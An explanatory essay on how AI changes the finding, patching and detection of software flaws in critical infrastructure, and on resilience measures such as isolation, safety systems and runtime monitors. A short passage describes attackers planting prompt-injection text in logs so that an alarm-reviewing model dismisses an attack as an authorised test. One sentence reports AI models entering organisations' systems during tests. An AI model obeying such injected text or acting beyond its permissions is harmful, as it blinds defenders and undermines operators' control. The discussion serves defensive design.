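AI-written proofs can rule out whole kinds of flaw, but most of the software that runs power grids, cars and banks has no such proof. Defenders still have to find flaws before that software ships, repair systems already in use, and stop attacks as they happen. AI has made finding flaws far cheaper, but repairs have not kept pace, and detecting attacks involves a statistical problem that a better model only partly solves.

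### Finding flaws

DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 42 teams entered the semifinals and seven reached the final in August 2025. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second, explains that the rules prohibited human interaction. Teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, and they scored more for speed and accuracy.

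For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs with 54 million lines of code. The seven systems together found 54 of them, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinals a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. (Some reports give lower percentages because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.)

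These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a company using only one should expect less. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The systems did find 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They supplied 11 patches for these, all for Java programs, as DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows. The sample is small, but the lack of C patches matters because most operating systems and many industrial controllers use C.

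Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed bank regulators. In the first month, about 50 partners used it on their own code and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. About 150 more organisations joined in June, including some power and water organisations that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name.

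The web browser Firefox shows how quickly a scan goes out of date. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the older model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Two Firefox versions later, Mozilla tested Mythos Preview and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Even an owner who scans with today's best model until it finds nothing more can expect a later model to find something.

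Outsiders can check only one part of Glasswing, Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. Claude first proposes candidate flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead. By convention, they have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

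| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms have also reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the rest may be less reliable. Claude's severity ratings tend to be too high as well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

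In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details early would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but lets anyone check later that the details have not changed.

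OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that between March and June the programme's code scanner examined more than 30,000 codebases, and people marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. Software judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed, about seven times as many, so any estimate of the programme's success depends heavily on how far one trusts the automatic count.

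By September, 2,000 approved organisations and teams were using Daybreak. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support, most of it meant for use within six months. Water companies, grid operators, local banks and others with small security budgets get priority.

### The repair gap

Repairs lag far behind the discovery of flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 Glasswing flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record by 2 November. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the project's results "a staggering failure" and found only 15 new fixes since September.

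Anthropic counts 629 patches, up from 421 in September, so repairs had not stalled, although they appear to have done so in VulnCheck's figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and has an interest in the debate. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repair privately in their own products.

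The gap is still growing by either measure. Between September and November, maintainers received about 2,800 new reports, or 13 for every new patch that Anthropic counted. If every report described a flaw that needed fixing, maintainers would need more than three years at that rate of patching to clear the reports they already have.

Maintainers have to read every report of a flaw, including those that turn out to be wrong. By early November Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports it had received from Anthropic. Its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. The teams are often tiny. Research cited by OpenAI found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied,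 fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

Owners who scan their own code can fix it faster. Customers of another Anthropic scanner patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to go through volunteers, according to the company.

Even after maintainers fix the latest version of a program, many companies keep running an older one. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, adapts fixes to these older versions in a project called Lightwell. The project has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers, and it repaired over 400 flaws in Java software in its first few months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Few other organisations could afford a project of that size. Gekker and colleagues also point out that cost, distribution and a lack of staff can keep an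 available fix from reaching the systems that need it.

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That share may rise, because many of the flaws are new and some attacks go unnoticed. Jay Jacobs and colleagues found in 2020 that attackers had exploited about 5% of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. At that rate, a utility with 1,000 known flaws might need to fix only about 50 urgently, but nobody can reliably predict which ones. Flaws that attackers already use, in devices they can reach, should come first.

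### Equipment that is hard to patch

Power stations and substations are among the slowest places to patch. According to POWER, an update may require a planned outage, a regulator's approval and work with the equipment's vendor, which together can take months or years. The vendor has to check that the new software does not interfere with protective functions, because a faulty patch could cut off power. Factories have a similar problem, since restarting a controller may mean stopping a production line. If the vendor has closed or no longer supports the device, a patch may never come, and the owner then has to replace the device or keep attackers away from it.

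The security company Modat and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre found 8,547 systems at wind and solar parks in 35 countries that should not be reachable from the internet but are. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions a turbine control page, open to anyone with a browser, that has a Stop button. Owners can disconnect such a page from the internet without a patch, and finding it does not take an advanced AI model.

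On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs CISA to make it easier for smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, check reported flaws and decide which patches matter most. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not let the government require a licence for new models.

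The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, had begun receiving reports of flaws by July. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that patches would have to arrive as quickly as new flaws were found.

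### Does AI favour defenders or attackers?

Some people expect AI to favour defenders in the end. They argue that a program has a finite number of flaws, that its owner can scan it before attackers do, and that a repaired flaw is gone for good, so attackers should run out of flaws as scans get better and cheaper. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of "zero-days", flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows about them. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

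A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws. Suppose it has 100 and each scan finds 90% of those that remain. After one round of repairs there are ten left, after two there is one, and after three there is about a 10% chance that any are left. But this assumes that a flaw missed by one scan is as likely as any other to be found by the next. A model probably misses the same difficult flaws each time, as the two scans of Firefox suggest. Programs also change. If every new version adds 20 flaws, and one scan per version finds 90% of all the flaws present, about two will remain after each scan.

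There is fairly strong evidence that owners can scan their code before attackers do. They can check new code before attackers see it, and Glasswing and Daybreak give many owners better tools than most attackers have. Open-source code is a partial exception, because attackers can read it while developers are still working on it.

The weakest assumption is that owners will fix the flaws they find. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them through Glasswing, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

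The argument that attackers have the advantage starts from this weakness. Old equipment stays vulnerable for years, attackers can exploit a flaw before most owners install the patch, and models that help them exploit flaws will soon be available without safeguards.

The difficulty of patching grid equipment supports the first of these claims. On speed, Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a serious flaw in widely used web software that became public on 21 October 2026. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit it four days earlier. Attackers later combined it with another flaw to take full control of 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out. A patch can even help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

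Attempts were widespread, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer, partly because attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target. In tests by Hacktron, which sells security services, leading AI models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models tested failed. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot block harmful requests or see who makes them.

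That protection is temporary. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Attackers have also started using AI to find new flaws. HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first known case of attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how long repairs take. If they get a model *L* months before attackers get an equally good one, and need *T* months to find and repair a flaw, attackers can exploit it for *T* − *L* months when *T* is greater than *L*. With a six-month head start, a browser maker that delivers a patch in one month finishes five months before attackers get their model. A substation controller that takes two years to patch is exposed for 18 months, and one that never gets a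 patch is exposed until somebody replaces it.

AI probably helps defenders more than attackers in browsers, cloud services and carmakers' servers, which have active owners and receive updates quickly. It probably helps attackers more against old industrial controllers, which AI-generated scripts already target, unless the owners cut off access to them. Averages across all software can hide this difference, and the equipment that is hardest to patch often does the most physical harm when it fails.

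### Ten million events a day

Until somebody repairs a flaw, defenders need to notice when an attacker uses it. Detection software monitors logins, network connections and commands for suspicious activity. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Suppose a utility's computers record 10 million events a day, ten of which are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore raises about ten true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the utility would need more than 200 people working eight hours a day to check them all.

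If *h* of *n* events are hostile, the share of alarms that are real is *dh*/(*dh* + *f*(*n* − *h*)), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Raising *d* to 100% would barely change this share. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million. Stefan Axelsson showed in 1999 that the false-alarm rate is usually what limits an intrusion detector.

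AI can help by checking the alarms. If a second model dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 99% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and ten true ones remain each day, which a small team could handle. The real improvement may be smaller, because the harmless events that look most like attacks could mislead both models. POWER reports that Amazon's cloud business says AI has cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes.

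Grouping alarms helps too, because an intrusion usually involves several steps. If the utility has 10,000 computers, each produces one false alarm a day on average. If false alarms occur independently, a given computer will have eight or more in a day about once in 100,000 days, so the utility would see this about once every ten days. An attacker whose ten hostile events all took place on one computer would therefore stand out.

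Attackers can avoid this by spreading their work across many machines or many days, like the intruders who spent 11 days studying the Polish heat plant. In practice, false alarms also come in clusters, because one faulty printer can set off hundreds. Still, defenders could do much better. Research that POWER attributes to the security company Palo Alto Networks found that in 75% of breaches, existing logs should have revealed unusual behaviour, but the evidence was scattered across separate tools and nobody acted on it in time.

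AI has helped stop some attacks that involve no software flaw. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Responding automatically

Software can disconnect an infected laptop in seconds, and this speed is the main reason to let it respond without waiting for a person. According to Palo Alto Networks, the fastest AI-assisted attacks take 25 minutes from break-in to data theft, while the average company takes days to notice an intruder.

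An AI defender that responds to alarms automatically can disconnect a healthy system when an alarm is false. Responding automatically is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* is the harm prevented if it is real, and *C* is the cost of acting if it is false. If one alarm in a thousand is real, *H* has to be about 1,000 times *C*. Disconnecting an office laptop, at a cost of $100 in lost work, would then have to prevent about $100,000 of harm, and disconnecting a power station at a cost of $1 million would have to prevent about $1 billion.

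If detection improves so that half the alarms are real, *H* only has to be greater than *C*. Even so, it makes sense to automate actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as suspending one account, and to have a person confirm more disruptive ones. The delay matters too, because a person who takes 20 minutes to confirm a shutdown will be too late to stop an attack that takes five.

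Attackers can also provoke a wrongful shutdown. For example, they might forge suspicious messages that appear to come from a grid's control centre, so that the defence software at each substation blocks the real control centre. This would cut off the operators without the attacker having to break into anything. The substations could guard against this by authenticating messages before treating them as evidence about the sender.

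### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software can cause enormous damage even when nobody attacks it. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 was for its Windows security software, which runs partly in the kernel. There it can watch every other program and is hard for malware to switch off.

The update required the software to use 21 pieces of data, but another part of the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside the permitted area. In an ordinary program, this error would usually crash only that program, but CrowdStrike's software was running in the kernel, where a fault crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checks before release had missed the mismatch.

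The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Many of the affected computers crashed at every restart before they could receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

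This was a common-mode failure, and CrowdStrike could have limited it by sending the update to a small group of computers first. If 1% of customers had received it an hour before the rest, roughly 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates. But security companies have a reason to hurry, because customers remain exposed to an attack until they receive the update meant to stop it.

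An attacker who controlled a similar update channel could deliberately cause harm on the same scale. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. The American government linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, but the hackers spied on only a small fraction of them.

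### The defender as a target

Defence software is an attractive target because it has access to so much, and it has to process whatever attackers send. A virus scanner opens suspicious files, so a flaw in the scanner may let an attacker use one of those files to take it over. Anthropic's list of flaws includes several in the virus scanner ClamAV and the network monitor Suricata.

An attacker may also be able to mislead detectors that learn what is normal from recent activity. If an intruder increases the data leaving a network by 2% a day, the daily amount doubles in 35 days, but no day looks very different from the one before. Comparing each day with a fixed past period would reveal the change, although it would also raise more false alarms as the business changed for legitimate reasons.

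Language models that review alarms are vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker can often choose text that ends up in a log, such as the name of a file or account, and could use it to tell the model that the activity is an authorised test. The defender cannot withhold this text from the model, because it is evidence. A design like CaMeL would keep injected text from adding new actions, but the text could still persuade the model that an attack was harmless.

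The damage a deceived AI defender can do depends on its permissions. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving AI agents detailed permissions that are set by policy and can be audited. An AI defender at a power company might be allowed to read logs and disconnect office laptops, but not to open breakers, change a controller's program, delete logs or expand its own permissions. An attacker who took it over could disrupt the office but could not use it to cause a blackout.

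The company could also let the defender disconnect only ten laptops an hour without approval. This would contain the damage if the defender made a mistake or was taken over, but it would be too slow in an outbreak that infected hundreds of machines. A person could raise the limit in an emergency.

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because instructions alone may not be enough, even without an attacker. In 2026, AI models from several companies entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

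## Resilience: staying safe and recovering after a successful attack

Some attacks will get past every patch, alarm and permission. Resilience means limiting the harm from these attacks and restoring service afterwards. It differs from prevention, which keeps attackers out, and from robustness, which keeps a system acting correctly when attackers manipulate its inputs. On a grid battery, replacing a factory password is prevention, and a controller that ignores one false temperature reading is robust. The battery is resilient if it disconnects before its cells overheat and staff can have it running again the next day.

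One measure of resilience is how much service customers lose. If an attack cuts off 300 megawatts for six hours, they lose 1,800 megawatt-hours. If spare lines limit the cut to 100 megawatts and crews restore power in two hours, they lose 200 megawatt-hours from the same attack.

*Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, advises manufacturers to plan for recovery because layered defences cannot remove every risk. In May 2026, CISA began CI Fortify, a similar programme for critical infrastructure. A CISA official described it as a plan for when cybersecurity fails, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026).

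### Starting from the worst outcome

No company can protect everything equally well, so it has to decide which harm matters most. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for this called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network.

Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* describes a method with four phases. Engineers first identify the outcomes that would harm the organisation most. They then map the equipment, software and suppliers involved, and work out how an attacker could use them to cause each outcome. Finally, they change the design to block that path. An early description of the method from Idaho National Laboratory also recommends tripwires, which alert staff when somebody starts to follow such a path.

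For a grid battery, the worst outcome might be a fire. An attacker could cause one by taking over the vendor's update server, changing the program that monitors cell temperature, and then charging the battery until the cells overheat. The company could defend the server better, but a future flaw might let the attacker back in. It could instead fit a software-free, heat-sensitive switch that cuts the current at a set temperature. The attacker could still take over the server and stop the battery from earning money, but could no longer use software to start a fire.

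The method depends on the engineers thinking of the right outcomes. A team that considered only fires might overlook a thousand batteries discharging at once. The method also takes a lot of work, and there is little evidence that it works. The laboratory tried it with a large electric utility and a national security organisation's equipment. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* calls the results "transformationally effective", but that appears to be the developers' own assessment.

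### Separated networks and one-way links

Another way to remove a digital path is to disconnect it. In guidance developed with international partners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect important systems and keep running them. A plant that unplugs its office network may find that its control computers relied on that network for logins, backups or the correct time.

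The guidance recommends disconnecting in stages as a threat grows. A power company might first block remote workers, then cut its links to its offices, then cut its links to other grid operators. It should decide in advance what triggers each step. It should also test all its vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss dependencies.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) set a target of keeping critical services running in isolation for three months. CISA's target is "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* adds that software licences and vendor contracts can make it harder to operate in isolation.

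If a company still needs data from an isolated plant, it can use a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other end, so the plant can send out readings but no command can travel back. Many ordinary programs wait for a reply to each message, so a badly installed diode can disrupt them.

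A diode also blocks useful commands. Trading software outside the site could monitor a battery through an outgoing diode but could not control when it charges. While isolated, the battery would need a simpler local program, perhaps one that follows a fixed daily schedule and responds to the grid frequency measured on site.

Isolated systems still need updates, and people usually carry these in on removable drives. Stuxnet probably reached Natanz on such a drive. If staff stop bringing in updates, known flaws remain, including those in the computers that check the drives for malware. A network may also be less isolated than its owner thinks, like the private mobile network that attackers used to reach the second Polish heat plant.

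Complete physical isolation may be impossible for a grid spread over thousands of square kilometres. In that case, the Australian guidance recommends encrypting messages with dedicated devices and treating the phone company's network as hostile. These measures keep an attacker from forging messages, but the attacker can still cut the link.

### Triton and protection that software cannot override

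A fuse, a pressure-relief valve or a mechanical speed limiter works even if an attacker controls every computer on the site. Many plants instead rely on a safety system, a separate set of industrial controllers that shuts down the process when a reading becomes dangerous. Attackers can target these controllers too, as they did in 2017.

An American indictment alleges that Evgeny Gladkikh, who worked for a Russian defence ministry institute, and others broke into a refinery outside the United States between May and September 2017 and installed malware called Triton on its Schneider Electric safety controllers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while it appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations. The refinery used ordinary automation,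 not AI.

Some of the safety controllers accepted new code only after somebody turned a physical key, but others were running with the key already in the position that allowed changes. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that Gladkikh found a controller that allowed changes, and that the safety system detected his code and shut the refinery down within minutes. The attackers were still in the network several weeks later, and they caused two emergency shutdowns in all.

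Schneider Electric said the system had detected a mismatch and worked as it should, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The shutdowns did work as intended, but the refinery was lucky that a fault in the malware triggered them. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* notes that attackers who only wanted to stop production could have done so more easily through the ordinary controls. The attackers in this case probably wanted to prevent a safe shutdown during a later attack.

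No message from the internet can turn the key, so it would have been a strong defence in the right position. It failed because people had to turn it back and didn't. A relief valve needs no such step, but it can corrode, someone on site can block it, and it protects only against excess pressure. Attackers may also trigger a physical protection on purpose. The plant then stays safe but loses production.

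### Barriers that fail together

A plant with a firewall, a safety controller and a relief valve has three barriers against an explosion. Suppose each fails one time in ten when attacked. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same flaw causes every failure, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third barriers add no protection.

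Most real systems lie between these extremes, but even a small overlap matters. Suppose one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that disables all three. That cause alone would make all three fail one time in a hundred, ten times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk.

Engineers therefore sometimes use redundant controllers with different hardware and software, and let the majority decide. If an attacker takes over one of three controllers, the other two outvote it. But different programs can still contain the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people at two universities write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent,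 partly because everyone found the same parts of the problem hard.

Learned models may be no more diverse, especially if they have the same training data. As with the altered traffic signs, an attack designed for one model may also work on another. The relief valve is a better backup for a safety controller than a second computer would be, because the valve and the controller have almost nothing in common. Diversity is also expensive, since staff have to maintain several systems and stock spare parts for each.

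### A simple monitor for a complex controller

A fuse can enforce a fixed limit on current, but a car's safe distance from an obstacle depends on its speed, so enforcing it requires software. Runtime assurance keeps that software small. A complex controller, such as a neural network, chooses the actions. A simple monitor watches the machine and hands control to a simple backup controller just before danger becomes unavoidable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

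The monitor has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. A state is safe only if the backup controller can still prevent an accident from there.

If a car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to start braking and then slows at rate *a*, it stops after

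*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes work and another 40 while they do, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the neural network drive until the gap to a stationary obstacle falls to 50 metres, then brakes. At 30 metres per second, the monitor would have to brake at 105 metres.

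This calculation does not depend on the neural network, so the guarantee is the same if the network was trained on poor data, misreads a sticker or is controlled by an attacker. Engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof. They also do not need to specify what a pedestrian looks like to the network, as long as the monitor has another way to measure the gap.

But the guarantee fails if the monitor's distance sensor reads 15 metres too long. The monitor brakes when the sensor shows 50 metres, but the obstacle is only 35 metres away. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes work and has 25 left, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25), or about 12 metres per second (44 km/h), even though the monitor followed its rule exactly. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that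 reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong picture of the world.

If engineers know that the error is never more than 15 metres, the monitor can brake at a reading of 65 metres, although it will brake unnecessarily more often. An attacker may be able to cause a larger error, but a second sensor of a different kind makes this harder. The monitor can use the shorter of the two readings, so the attacker has to lengthen both. The guarantee can also fail on an icy road.

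An attacker who takes over the AI must not be able to change the monitor. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran both on one chip but in isolated partitions. The neural network ran on an ordinary operating system, while the protected partition held the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented faults that the learned controller would have caused. This protection depends on the security of the chip and the software that separates the partitions. The study did not focus on attacks on that isolation.

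The backup controller usually has to be simple enough to verify, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that removes this requirement. The backup controller keeps proposing short plans that should end in a safe state. The monitor checks each plan, and if one fails, the machine can still carry out the last plan that passed. In simulations, this kept groups of F-16 fighters from colliding even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

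F-16s provide the best evidence that runtime assurance works outside the laboratory. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. But the system was overriding a human pilot, not an AI, and nobody was attacking its sensors.

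The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. The system also stays inactive if equipment it relies on has failed, so that a bad reading cannot make it fly the aircraft into the ground. This is a sensible protection against faults, but an attacker who could forge a failure report might be able to disable the system.

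Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor adds cost, complexity and another target for attackers, and they recommend one only where a simple controller could not do the whole job. The backup also needs a safe action. A car can stop, though a fleet of stopped robotaxis can block a city's streets. An aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps by circling.

### Working by hand

When control computers fail or operators no longer trust them, people may have to run the system by hand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* advises operators to practise this. Ukrainian companies used manual control to restore power after the 2015 cyberattack.

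The aluminium maker Norsk Hydro had to do the same in March 2019, when criminals encrypted its computers and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay. Many plants kept working with paper instructions and manual controls, and some retired employees who remembered how to work this way came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

Manual operation needs equipment that people can work by hand, instructions on paper, a way to communicate, and enough staff. A utility with 200 substations and 40 trained crews can staff only one substation in five at a time. Some tasks are also too fast for people. Nobody can adjust a battery's output by hand within a second of a change in the grid's frequency, so the fallback for that task has to be simple local automation.

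Manual work also gives operators time to rebuild the computers, which requires clean copies of their software. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The servers that managed its logins had been backing one another up, and the malware destroyed all but one, which survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk could have avoided relying on luck by deliberately keeping a copy offline.

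### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators carry out a black start, beginning with a station that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric plant or a small generator with a battery. They use its power to start a larger station, connect some customers, and build up an island of working grid. They then match the frequency and timing of neighbouring islands and join them.

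Operators restarting a grid after a blackout have to add customers in small steps, because a newly powered section, or island, has little energy stored in its spinning machines. Adding 40 megawatts of load to a large 60-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy makes its frequency fall by only 0.006 hertz per second. On a new island with 2 gigawatt-seconds, the same load makes it fall by 0.6 hertz per second. Demand can also be higher than usual after an outage, because every heater and refrigerator switches on at once.

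A power grid can be restarted quickly when its equipment is mostly undamaged, neighbouring grids have power and no attacker is interfering. All three were true after the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which was not caused by a cyberattack. Operators used hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, and had the Spanish transmission grid working again within about 16 hours.

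In 2018, DARPA and the US Department of Energy ran an exercise on Plum Island, near New York, in which utility crews tried to restart a small isolated grid while hackers attacked it. The attacks undid some of the crews' progress. Researchers also used the exercise to try out tools for finding malware and checking readings without relying on the compromised network. Because the grid was so small, the exercise is weak evidence of how long a national restart would take under attack.

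Communication problems could slow the response to an attack. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that CISA, which coordinates the civilian response, lacks clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis. It proposes a physical operations centre where officials could work together if digital networks failed.

Small energy sources may make it easier to restart a grid after an attack. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025) argues that if generation is spread over many sites, attackers would have to disable more targets, and that advanced batteries could help to restart the grid and supply hospitals and military bases first. It also warns that a flaw shared by many of these devices could shut them down across several regions at once, and that most American states have no binding security rules for them.

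If an attack destroys large transformers, the affected areas may need spares to avoid a long wait for new ones. In a 2012 trial, the US government moved specially designed spare transformers from St Louis to Houston, where crews had them working in less than six days. But the trial replaced only one set of transformers, and an attack on many sites could require more spares and heavy transport than are available.

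### Are the fallbacks worth their cost?

One objection is that these fallbacks are disappearing. Automated plants employ fewer people who know the manual controls, new equipment may not have any, and companies save money by holding fewer spares. Regular drills can preserve some skills, but probably not enough to run a whole modern grid by hand. A more realistic goal, set out in the Australian guidance, is to identify the most important customers, such as hospitals, water plants and military bases, and plan to supply them first.

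Utilities can also share spares, which is cheaper if they all use the same designs. However, identical controllers have the same vulnerabilities. This is less of a problem for transformers, whose windings and iron cores contain no software, so it makes sense to standardise the heavy equipment and keep some variety in the computers that control it.

The other objection is that fallbacks cost money every year and may never be needed. Suppose a utility spends $2 million a year on crews, spares and drills that would prevent $150 million of harm in a major attack. If such an attack comes once in 50 years, the fallbacks save $3 million a year on average and are worth having. If it comes once in 100 years, they save only $1.5 million a year, which is less than they cost. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth.

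But many fallbacks are useful even without an attack, because the same crews, spares and restart plans help after storms, fires and faulty updates. If that saves the utility's region another $1 million a year, the spending is worthwhile in both cases. This argument is weaker for measures that help only against attackers, such as data diodes.

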